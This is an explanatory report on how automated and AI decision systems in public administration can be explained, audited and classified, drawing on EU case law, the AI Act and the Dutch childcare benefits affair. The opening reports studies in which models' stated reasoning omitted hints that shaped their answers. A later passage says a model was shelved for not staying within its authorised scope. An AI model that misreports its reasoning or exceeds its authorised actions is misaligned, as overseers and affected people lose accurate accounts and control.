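Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but their explanations can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that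 included it, so lack of space was not the reason.

Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. But there is also evidence from inside a model that its account of how it did even a simple task can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

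People also invent reasons after the fact, and a court can judge whether an official's stated reason justifies a refusal without knowing what the official was thinking. A language model's explanation can be useful in the same way, as an argument that someone can check against the law and the file. It is much less useful to an auditor looking for everyone else affected by the same error, because she needs the actual cause. If a model gives a missing lease as its reason for refusing a claim, she should add the lease, run the claim several times and see whether the decision changes.

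### How transparent are rules in practice?

The three rules in the housing example avoid these difficulties because each rule is its own explanation, but that isn't true of every rule-based system.

Siala and colleagues studied sets of if–then rules that software had learned from data, a kind of model many people consider readable. They looked for overlap, where one case can satisfy two rules with different outcomes. Suppose one rule grants the benefit to parents earning under €1,400 and another refuses anyone with savings above €10,000. A parent with an income of €1,250 and savings of €12,000 satisfies both, so her result depends on a tie-breaking method that appears in neither rule. Among pairs of rules with different outcomes, about 50% overlapped in the sets learned by a program called Orange, and 99% in those learned by one called Boomer. Boomer's result is unsurprising because it is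 designed to combine the votes of many rules, but this means that reading just one rule reveals little about the decision.

Decision trees don't have this problem, since each case follows a single path, but they often contain redundant conditions. A tree might refuse applicants who earn over €1,400 and pay less than €700 in rent, and also refuse those who earn over €1,400 and pay €700 or more. An applicant whose refusal letter quoted the first path might think her low rent was part of the reason and waste her appeal on proving that she pays more. The researchers found that, on average, about a third of the conditions were redundant in 175 classification trees learned with scikit-learn, a popular toolkit.

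These results concern learned rules, so they can't show how often rules written by people have the same defects. Written rules can overlap, though, as the two exceptions in CUTECat's invented income tax did.

A rule can also be hard to see because it is part of a form's design. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that American examiners must use when they first decide a claim for disability benefits. It takes them through a five-step legal test on a series of screens and generates the official explanation that judges later read. In version 9.0, the Social Security Administration changed the software's settings, but not the regulation, to stop examiners from "inadvertently" using one rule to direct a decision.

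Talbert worries that a judge who reads the explanation can't see which options the software withheld. An argument the examiner considered and rejected may look the same as one the program never allowed. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't show that eCAT led to any wrong refusals. The change may simply have prevented a common legal mistake. His other example has clearer consequences. One study estimated that releases fell by half when US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations their risk-assessment tool could make. In either case, an auditor would need a history of the screens and settings as well as the rules.

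A simple written rule may be no easier to inspect than a neural network when outsiders can't get access to it. Researchers had to simulate France's CRISTAL software for this reason. A private supplier may claim that its code is a trade secret, and an agency whose contract gives it no access to the code can't show it to an auditor.

People may not know that there is a rule to ask for. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to let computer programs make decisions. According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, only four disclosed in their required public information that they used automated decisions, and those four were unclear about how the decisions worked. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that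 they used them, and ten didn't mention them. None of the 23 had published a policy on using them.

An agency may have the authority and not use it, so the 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding something. The reviewers searched for outside evidence but didn't ask the agencies. Their detailed results list such evidence for three agencies that had disclosed nothing, although the main text gives the number as two. One of these agencies stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but didn't mention that a program calculated fees in its online portal. Most automated decisions in the Australian government come from fairly simple rules, so a disclosure policy that covers only AI would miss most of them.

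### What the EU Court of Justice requires

Few applicants have the time or skill to audit a system themselves. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

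A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too great a risk. The Court had already held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. It now held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

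Sending the formula for $z$ to the parent who applied for housing benefit would probably fail this test. The authority could instead explain that it considered her income, rent and child, and that she would have received the benefit if her income had been €132 lower. She could check and contest those facts, and an auditor could verify the €132 figure by rerunning the model. But she couldn't tell from the explanation whether the 10,000 old claims were a sound basis for judging her need.

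The Court also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state can't settle the question in advance with such a rule.

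## What changes when rules and learned models are combined?

Dun & Bradstreet assessed the credit of the Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract, and the phone company acted on that assessment. Many automated systems similarly split the work, with a learned model doing one part and written rules another. Solozobov calls this the most common design in live systems for risk decisions such as fraud detection, though he gives no count.

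Four arrangements are common: a learned score triggers a fixed rule, written rules limit a model's output, a language model calls a rule-based calculator, or a language model drafts rules for people to approve. Each removes some risks but creates new ones where the rules and the model interact.

### A learned score that triggers a fixed rule

Solozobov gives the example of a fraud model that scores a payment at 0.72. A written rule sends only payments scoring 0.75 or higher to a reviewer, so this one goes through and later proves fraudulent. An investigator has to work out whether the model scored the payment too low or the threshold was wrong for payments of that type. The model and the rule often have separate logs, in different formats and kept for different periods. Data scientists are responsible for the model and business or compliance staff for the rule, and neither group may understand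 how the two interact.

The written rules make the system easier to audit because anyone can read the threshold and the consequence. A combined system automatically produces three of the six kinds of evidence Solozobov looks for, which puts it between a learned model alone and rules alone. But the learned model's false alarms, bad proxies and distribution shift remain.

Combining the two creates a new risk, because the rule is applied to the model's estimate as if it were a fact. If a fraud score of 0.80 means that four in five such cases are fraudulent, a rule that stops payment at that score also stops it in the one in five cases that are legitimate.

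The rule's effect can also change without anyone editing the rule. Suppose the housing authority retrains its model and the constant in the formula rises from 2.0 to 2.3. The cut-off is still 0.70, but the implicit income limit for a parent paying €560 in rent rises from about €1,288 to €1,363. Someone who reviews only changes to the written rules would miss this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

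In the Netherlands, a learned risk score helped to select families who then faced a very harsh rule for repaying childcare allowances. The tax office, which paid the allowances, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

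The model scored applications for the risk that they were incorrect or fraudulent, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty's researchers concluded that the citizenship input gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores, as DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports.

Inspectors also kept records of parents' second nationality and used them to decide which families to investigate, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). This differed from the model's input, which was a yes-or-no answer to whether a parent was a Dutch citizen, so a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports counted as Dutch.

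How much a family had to repay depended on the law and on how officials and judges read it, not on the model. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax office held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share was not entitled to any allowance for that year, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

A hypothetical parent has a childcare bill of €12,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000. She can prove that she paid €1,800 of her own €2,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing reading, she owes the full €10,000 because she cannot prove the other €200. If the tax office had covered the same proportion of the €11,800 in costs she could prove, she would have owed about €167.

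The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021. Its decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), concerned three uses of nationality data:

- The tax office kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted in January 2014.
- It used applicants' nationality in its search for organised fraud, although it did not need to.
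- It used "Dutch/not Dutch" as an indicator in the system that automatically marked applications as risky.

The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory. In May 2018, the tax office still held dual-nationality records on more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), but this figure counts records, not wrongly accused families. It also should not be added to the 270,000 people on a separate fraud blacklist, for which the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million, as Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports.

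A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax office and also the lawmakers and courts responsible for the repayment rules. DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) says the inquiry found that algorithms played a key part. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), however, calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal.

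Amnesty's description fits the facts better. Without the nationality input, the model might have spread false suspicion more evenly, but a family under investigation could still have lost a whole year's allowance because of €200. A proportionate repayment rule would have made most of those debts far smaller, but the selection would still have been discriminatory. Because the model affected who was investigated and the rule set the size of the debt, checking either part alone would have underestimated the harm.

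### Written rules that limit a model's output

Rules can also run after a model to block outputs that people have decided it must never produce. The invented housing score ignores savings, so an applicant with €50,000 in the bank could still get the benefit. A rule that refuses anyone with savings of €10,000 or more would always prevent this, and a tester could confirm that the rule works without understanding the model.

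In computer security, programmers already write down who may do what, using policy languages such as Cedar, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions. Software checks each request against these policies before allowing it. The paper proposes a "legal interlock" that would likewise check actions before they happen.

Such rules remove only the errors they test for. The parent on €1,300 whose probability is 0.69 would still miss the benefit, because her case breaks no limit. Rules are also better at checking numbers and actions than meaning. A rule could stop a chatbot from quoting a benefit above €300, but a rule that recognises every false statement about the law would be much harder to write.

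A rule that limits a model's output can cause wrong decisions, and its effect may be difficult to see from outside. When US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations their risk-assessment tool could make, someone reading a recommendation to detain could not tell whether the underlying assessment supported detention. An auditor needs both the model's original output and the final result. It also helps to track how often the rules change the output. If they overturn 2% of outputs one year and 10% the next, the model or the cases have probably changed.

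### A language model that calls a rule-based calculator

A language model can let people describe their situation in their own words while a rule-based program does the calculation. Suppose someone writes to the housing authority: "I earn 1,250 a month, my rent is 560, and my daughter stays with me every other week." The language model extracts the facts, the program applies the three written rules, and the language model puts the result into a sentence.

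This removes arithmetic mistakes by the language model, provided it uses the program and copies the result correctly. But the model still has to decide how to record the daughter. If it records her as a child, the program awards €280. If it doesn't, the income limit falls to €1,100 and the program refuses the claim. The calculation is exact in both cases, so a wrong answer may look more trustworthy than one the language model made up.

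*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested a similar division of labour on tax cases. In the hardest version, models had to translate the facts and some of the tax rules into a logic program without seeing worked examples. The smaller models solved at most a handful of cases, while all the larger ones solved at least 10%. Newer models would probably do better, but even a solver that works correctly can't fix errors in the translation.

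The calculator may also be wrong. According to *TaxCalcBench* (2025), tax software should be correct for every possible taxpayer, but the US tax authority maintains no calculator that companies could check theirs against.

Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, a paper from August 2026, describes a business system built to keep a language model away from the calculation. Wu led work on it at Apple between 2021 and 2024. It answered sales staff's questions about sales and stock as follows:

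1. A language model helps the user complete a vague request, for instance by asking which city she means.
2. Fixed code looks for a match among a few thousand question templates written in advance.
3. The software shows the user the exact question it is about to answer, and she confirms it.
4. Fixed code turns the question into a database query, and the database calculates the figure.

If no template matches, the software declines and suggests questions it can answer. It can also detect some questions that sound clear but have no single correct answer. For example, a shop could belong to both the "premium-tier" and "standard authorized" classes. Adding the two classes' sales would count some shops twice, so the software asked the user to choose one class. A language model that writes its own query might return the inflated total.

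Wu compares this design with two others his team built. One language model was trained to write the whole query, and the other used tools to look up names and dates before writing a query.

| | Rule-grounded system | End-to-end model | Tool-based successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only questions that fit a template | Broader | Broadest |
| How errors appear | Visible refusal | Fluent wrong answer | Fluent wrong answer |
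| Audit trail | Full, because a question always produces the same query | None | Partial, from the record of tool calls |
| Who does the arithmetic | The database | The model | The database |
| What happened to it | Main system for most of about two years | Never deployed | Took over from the rule-grounded system |

The table makes the rule-grounded system look slightly better than it is. Wu admits elsewhere in the paper that a wrongly written template also produces a wrong figure without warning. A user may also confirm a question carelessly.

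Wu thinks the choice of successor supports his approach, because the successor kept the arithmetic in the database and left a partial record. The choice supports his approach only partly, since the company also gave up visible refusals and repeatable answers in exchange for broader coverage. Other organisations may well make the same trade.

The paper publishes no accuracy figures. Wu did not test his central claim that users notice a refusal more readily than a fluent mistake, or record how often the system declined to answer. The refusal rate would matter a great deal in a benefits office, where somebody has to help each person the software turns away.

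### A language model that drafts rules for people to approve

Developers can also use a language model before a system goes live, to turn a law or policy manual into code. Once people have approved the code, the language model plays no part in individual decisions. The same facts then always give the same result, and an auditor can read the rules. The main danger is still that the code mistranslates the law, but a model now writes the first draft and can produce rules faster than people can check them.

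Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested GPT-4o, an older language model, on the rules for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) reports the results. In one experiment, the model filled in a template of rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas using only its training, and got none of the income and asset limits right. It did much better on rules that vary little between states, such as work requirements.

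When software supplied relevant passages from the policy manuals, the model filled in every category correctly except one in each state. For Georgia, the document collection lacked the passage on how long an approval lasts, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving it blank.

Writing working code was harder. The researchers gave the model an excerpt from Georgia's manual and asked for a program to determine whether an applicant must register for work. They tried three ways of instructing it:

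| Instructions | Did the program run? | Was the output correct? | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | Yes, but unstable | No | Used an applicant's school status without ever asking for it |
| Detailed request | Yes, more reliably | Partly | Wrote thresholds into the code, where they are hard to update |
| Separate steps: summary, outline, code | No | No | Treated every carer as exempt |

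The step-by-step method did badly because mistakes carried over from one step to the next. The summary described people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. Someone who reviewed only the final code could easily miss a lost exemption, because there would be no faulty line to notice.

These results come from one model and, for the coding test, one rule in one state. The researchers judged the programs by hand, without test cases written by policy experts. Newer models may write much better code, so the kinds of error are more informative than the error rates.

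Human approval is only as good as the reviewer's ability to find such errors. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a researcher asked a January 2024 version of ChatGPT to turn four legal statements into code, and did not notice three of its failures until he was preparing the paper. He had only four statements to check, whereas the program for the main American income tax form in OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, has 2,441 lines, according to *Law And Order*.

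Giving lawyers something they can read can make review easier. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes how a language model turns part of the GDPR into both plain if–then rules and code, which legal experts then check and correct. This should help experts catch wrong conditions, but they still have to compare the rules with the law to notice a missing condition.

Reviewers may also approve a mistake because they misread the law in the same way as the model. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested for this using records of real outcomes. Bae wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized, and compared its results with 10,901 yearly statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The program agreed with the companies 83–86% of the time. Agreement rose to 89–90%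 once Bae added one transitional provision, which is not in the main text of the statute and let some firms keep their old status until March 2018.

Four language models then wrote their own versions from different selections of the law. For three of them, the provisions chosen by Bae's method seemed to help more when he graded the results against his own program than when he graded them against the companies' statements. Part of this difference follows from how he set up the comparison, and he treats the finding as exploratory. Still, it gives agencies a reason to have different people interpret the law and write the answers used for grading.

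Comparing a rule with records of past practice is a useful second check, but it can't prove that the rule is lawful. A program that reproduced Robodebt's unlawful averaging would have matched thousands of the department's decisions.

### Agents: overseeing a sequence of actions

In the four arrangements, people can usually check one output at a time, such as a score, an answer or a draft rule. An agent, however, takes a series of actions, each of which can affect the next. For example, a housing authority's agent might receive an email asking it to change an applicant's address. It updates the address, sends a new login code there, and later accepts a new bank account from whoever uses the code. Each step may be within the agent's permissions, and an official who approved the steps separately might see nothing wrong, but together they could send a family's benefit to a fraudster.

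Small error rates also compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). A later check may catch some errors, but it can't always undo them, for example when a payment has already gone to the wrong account.

The risks of agents also depend on their design. Solozobov gives low scores to groups of agents that delegate work to one another, but expects fewer problems from a single agent with a fixed set of tools and actions. Wu suggests extending his principle to agents, so that a language model may influence which action the software proposes but never which one it carries out. Fixed code would turn each confirmed request into exactly one permitted action. He presents this as a hypothesis and has not built such a system.

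For a benefits office, this would mean enforcing an agent's permissions in separate software and requiring a person to review the whole sequence before any step that is hard to reverse. Written instructions to the agent are a weaker safeguard because it may not follow them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

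## When does a system affect people, and when does it only handle administration?

Routine office work can harm people. In the hypothetical housing authority example, changing an applicant's address was the agent's first step towards paying a family's benefit to a fraudster. How carefully people need to check a system depends on how its output can affect people, as well as on how the software works.

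A use is consequential when the output decides, or materially shapes, what happens to a particular person. Michigan's MiDAS was consequential because its findings led the state to take money from people's wages. In routine administration, the output only moves, formats or organises work, as when software books meeting rooms or numbers the pages of a file.

Whether a system affects people or only handles administration depends on how it is used. An office could use the same address-matching software to print labels for a newsletter or to choose which households inspectors visit. The type of system doesn't settle the question, because a three-line rule can take away someone's income and a deep neural network can be used just to straighten scanned pages.

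### Between the two

Many uses fall in between, and six features help to place them. The most important is influence on the outcome, because a wrong output that changes nothing does no harm. An authority can measure influence by giving the same 200 old claims to two groups of officials, showing only one group the software's output, and counting how often their decisions differ. It would also need a third group that doesn't see the output, to measure how often officials disagree without the software.

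Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. An authority that overcharges someone by €40 can correct the error with a refund. A tenant whose housing benefit arrives a month late also gets her money, but if her landlord has already evicted her, the payment won't restore her home.

The number of people matters because even a very low error rate can harm many of them. Suppose software sorts five million letters a year with 99.99% accuracy, sending 500 to the wrong place. If one in 50 of those is an appeal with a deadline, ten people a year could lose their right to appeal.

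People also need to be able to notice an error and contest it. If an applicant's letter is put in the wrong tray, she hears nothing and may assume that the authority is still considering her case. If she had received a refusal, she would know that something had happened, even if she didn't understand why.

Several of these problems are worse for vulnerable people. A three-week delay is a nuisance for someone with savings but can leave someone without savings unable to pay rent. A person who is in detention, has dementia or can't read the language of the letter is also less likely to find a mistake in time.

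### How office work can decide a case

Mail sorting is routine work, but a mistake in it can cause someone to lose an appeal. Suppose an applicant has 30 days to appeal against the refusal of a benefit, and her letter reaches the authority on day 26. The sorting software mistakes it for a change of address and puts it in a tray with a ten-day backlog. A clerk opens it on day 36 and forwards it to the appeals team, which goes by the date it receives a letter. The team rejects the appeal as late, without anyone considering whether she was entitled to the benefit. If the mailroom had stamped the letter on arrival and the appeals team had used that date, the mistake would only have delayed her appeal by ten days.

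Robodebt's letters to old addresses did similar damage, since a missing reply could lead to a debt.

The order in which an office handles claims can harm people even if it eventually decides every claim. Suppose a housing office has 1,000 claims waiting and decides 50 a day. The tenant in position 900 waits 18 working days. If her landlord can evict her after 15, she may lose her home even though the office later grants her claim. The order matters even more when money is limited. If all 1,000 applicants qualify but the fund can pay only 600, the last 400 in the queue get nothing. Anyone can check a queue that follows the date of arrival, but a model that puts "simple" claims first might keep sending people with irregular work to the back.

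Software that detects duplicate files can do little damage if it marks exact copies and leaves them in place. It becomes riskier when it guesses whether two records concern the same person. If a father and son with the same name and address both claim a benefit, the software might close the son's claim as a duplicate.

A program that calculates application fees can prevent people from applying, even though the calculation is simple arithmetic and people can usually reclaim an overcharge. Some offices won't open an application until they receive the fee. If the program fails to apply an exemption for refugees and charges €200, a refugee who doesn't have €200 can't apply.

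Translation software can change the evidence in a case. For example, an asylum seeker's language may have one word for both "uncle" and "cousin". The software might translate it as "uncle" in the record of her first interview and "cousin" in the second. An official who can't read the original would see a contradiction and might start to doubt the rest of her account.

A summary can mislead by leaving something out. A 60-page medical file may contain a single sentence that says the claimant can't stand for more than ten minutes. If the summary omits it and the official deciding the claim reads nothing else, she may refuse a disability benefit for lack of evidence, and the refusal will look reasonable to anyone who checks it only against the summary.

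How a tribunal schedules hearings usually affects only people's convenience. But if its software gives someone a 9 a.m. hearing and the first bus from her village arrives at 9:40, the tribunal may decide her case without her.

In most of these examples, harm occurs because a later step treats the output as final. An office can therefore bring some uses closer to routine administration without improving the software. It can count deadlines from the date of arrival, have a person check suspected duplicates before closing a claim, or read a translated statement back to the witness through an interpreter.

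### The EU's four exemptions

The European Union has had to write this distinction into law. Its AI Act lists uses in eight areas, including public benefits, recruitment and justice, and normally classifies AI systems for those uses as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Article 6(3) allows a provider, typically the company that developed the system, to exempt it if it meets any one of four conditions:

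- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
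- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports these examples from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles.

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Amsterdam's Smart Check would almost certainly have counted as profiling, since it used applicants' earlier benefits and assets to predict whether their claims deserved investigation.

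Profiling can also affect the staff. The Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool might qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to predict or judge anything about them.

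For courts, recital 61 adds that the high-risk category should not cover purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples are removing names from judgments, communication between staff, and administrative tasks. The Commission's draft also lists checking whether someone has paid a court fee, and assigning cases to judges according to their specialisation, workload and holidays. Assigning cases could become high-risk if the software also assessed a case, for example to decide whether it needed one judge or a panel.

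### A narrow reading

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, interpret the exemptions narrowly because these are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Each condition must be read together with the general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under recital 53, as the draft paraphrases it, such a system affects neither the substance of the decision nor, therefore, its outcome.

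This makes the conditions stricter than they sound. Software may file a visa applicant's documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or label them "useful" and "less useful", because that would involve judging the evidence. A tool may help a benefits official prepare a decision by providing references to the relevant law, but recommending what to do with a particular claim goes beyond preparation. A tool that improves finished work may point out a contradiction, but it may not produce a substantially different answer.

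The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, so adding a person to approve the output isn't enough to exempt a system. Human involvement can at most help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves completed work. This rule is sensible because a provider could otherwise exempt a system that recommends refusals by adding an "approve" button, whether or not officials ever disagreed with it.

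The draft gives many pairs of examples that look similar but fall on different sides of the line.

| Area | High-risk | Exempt or outside the listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Flags sickness-benefit applications for a person to check for fraud | Suggests which office or official should assess an application |
| Benefits | Answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim | Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age |
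| Recruitment | Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | Schedules interviews around people's calendars and accessibility needs |
| Recruitment | Turns a background check into a risk score | Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register |
| Justice | Analyses the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents | Searches case law by keyword or area of law |
| Justice | Recommends whether a court should admit a claim | Sorts claims into types, such as contract or inheritance |

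The Commission treats the fraud flag as high-risk, even though a person investigates and decides, because the flag determines which applicants face extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. It also treats as high-risk any software that assesses applications for income support and sets their priority when money or staff time is short, because the software can affect when people get help and whether they get it at all.

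The draft is less cautious about translations and summaries. It exempts software that translates benefit applications, on the grounds that translation is unavoidable but not decisive for eligibility. But an official who needs a translation usually can't check it, so the software can determine what evidence the official sees without recommending a decision. The draft also exempts software that summarises medical reports, as long as the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Even with that requirement, a busy official may not open the full report.

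The Commission accepts that mistakes in an automatic transcript of a court hearing may affect fundamental rights, but it still places transcription software outside the high-risk category because the software's purpose is technical recording. It also lists finding delivery addresses and sending documents among the ancillary tasks for courts, but a court that sends a summons to an old address could decide the case in that person's absence.

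These examples show that the Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose, not by the worst harm a mistake could cause. This gives providers a reasonably clear rule to apply before they sell a product, but an authority can't tell from the classification which of its administrative systems could harm someone. Software outside the Act's definition of AI can be just as harmful, since a simple written rule could misroute the same appeal.

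### Several systems, one decision

The draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The combination is then high-risk, even if one part would qualify for an exemption by itself. This prevents providers from avoiding high-risk status by dividing a system into parts that each look harmless.

One of the Commission's examples is a system that helps judges with large numbers of similar cases:

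1. It extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups claims with similar facts.
2. It searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of legal reasoning.
3. It suggests passages for the new decision, based on how the earlier cases ended.

A tool that only did the first step, grouping claims, could be exempt as preparation. As part of the full system, the same step is high-risk because the grouping affects which earlier cases the software finds, and so what it suggests to the judge. If the software put a claim in the wrong group, the judge might read a well-written draft based on the wrong precedents.

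The rule also covers agents that carry out linked actions. For the housing authority's agent, this means assessing the address change, the login code and the new bank account together, rather than as separate office tasks, if they serve a high-risk purpose. Functions can keep their exemption if they are separable and don't feed into outputs that materially influence the decision. It may be hard to tell whether a function is separable when one language model reads the letters, summarises them and suggests the next step.

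### The draft's status

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal note dated 20 November 2026, reports that the consultation on the guidelines closed in July but the Commission had not yet adopted the final text. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised to adopt it by the end of the year. The high-risk rules for the listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so providers should still have time to adapt.

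The examples may change before then. The European Commission points out that even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines, and a provider that departs from them would need a good explanation.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a decision split between two organisations in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which concerned the GDPR rather than the AI Act. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the data behind the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual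 factors and their weights secret.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decisions because it only supplied a number and the bank decided whether to lend.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

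The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. A bank employee could take the refusal outside Article 22 by signing it, because the decision would no longer be solely automated. The bank would not usually know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it as a decision-maker. The applicant could then have nobody to ask for an explanation, even though the score had in effect decided the application.

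Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends partly on how the recipient uses it. If one bank refuses nearly everyone with a score below 90 and another uses the score only to choose which payslips to request, the same score could be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. Under the AI Act, a provider instead has to classify its system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it. A system for assessing people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk whichever bank buys it.

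*SCHUFA* concerned a probability score, so it doesn't establish that a translation or a summary can also be a decision. But the Court's reasoning is useful for judging administrative systems. An official who signs every refusal may still be relying almost entirely on the software's output. Showing whether reviewers actually depart from such outputs requires evidence beyond the signature.

### Should providers judge their own exemption?

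Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its own product meets one of the four conditions. This creates a conflict of interest, because an exempt system avoids most of the high-risk duties. A company that sells summarising software can save money by calling it preparatory. The company may also know little about how officials use the software, and may have no reason to find out whether they still read the full reports.

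Defenders can argue that advance approval would be slow and expensive. If a regulator had to examine every document sorter and interview scheduler, it would have less time for systems that refuse benefits. The Act instead requires the provider to document its reasons in an assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use. The provider has to describe the system's purpose, explain which condition applies, and show why the system doesn't profile people. Regulators can ask for the assessment at any time.

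The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database, where a buyer can look it up. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement when the EU revised the Act in 2026, but Parliament and the Council kept it and simplified the information required, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Keeping it was a good decision, because without the register an outsider would struggle to find out that a provider had exempted its system, let alone challenge its reasons.

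National market surveillance authorities can re-examine a system's classification and order the provider to correct it. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A disclaimer offers little protection, because regulators can look at sales material as well as the terms of use. A company that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants can't avoid the rules by excluding recruitment in the small print.

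These safeguards work best when someone has a reason to investigate. A summary with a missing sentence may not attract the attention that a ranked list of applicants does. The register also has a gap, because a provider must enter a system that falls within a listed use even if it qualifies for an exemption, but does not have to enter one that it considers outside the listed uses. Court software that finds addresses and sends documents could therefore be missing from the register, although its mistakes might cause someone to miss a hearing.

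Providers also can't foresee everything buyers will do. If an authority buys an exempt document sorter and starts using it to rank claimants, the authority may legally become the provider and take on a provider's duties. A smaller change may have no legal effect but still matter. For example, officials who used to read every medical report may gradually come to rely on the summaries. The provider probably won't notice, but the authority can detect the change by recording how often officials open the full report before deciding.

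## How do current laws match oversight to the system and its use?

A provider needs one of the AI Act's four exemptions only if its product is an AI system. Software that applies written rules may fall outside the Act, even if its output determines whether a family can pay its rent. Some other laws apply based on how a decision affects a person, regardless of the technique used to make it.

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that both meet its definition of AI and count as high-risk.

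### What the AI Act counts as AI

Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy and infers how to turn its input into an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation, that can affect its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the full definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little software. For example, a program has some autonomy if it can produce a recommendation from facts a person typed in. A system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the French inspection score isn't excluded just because the Cnaf freezes its weights.

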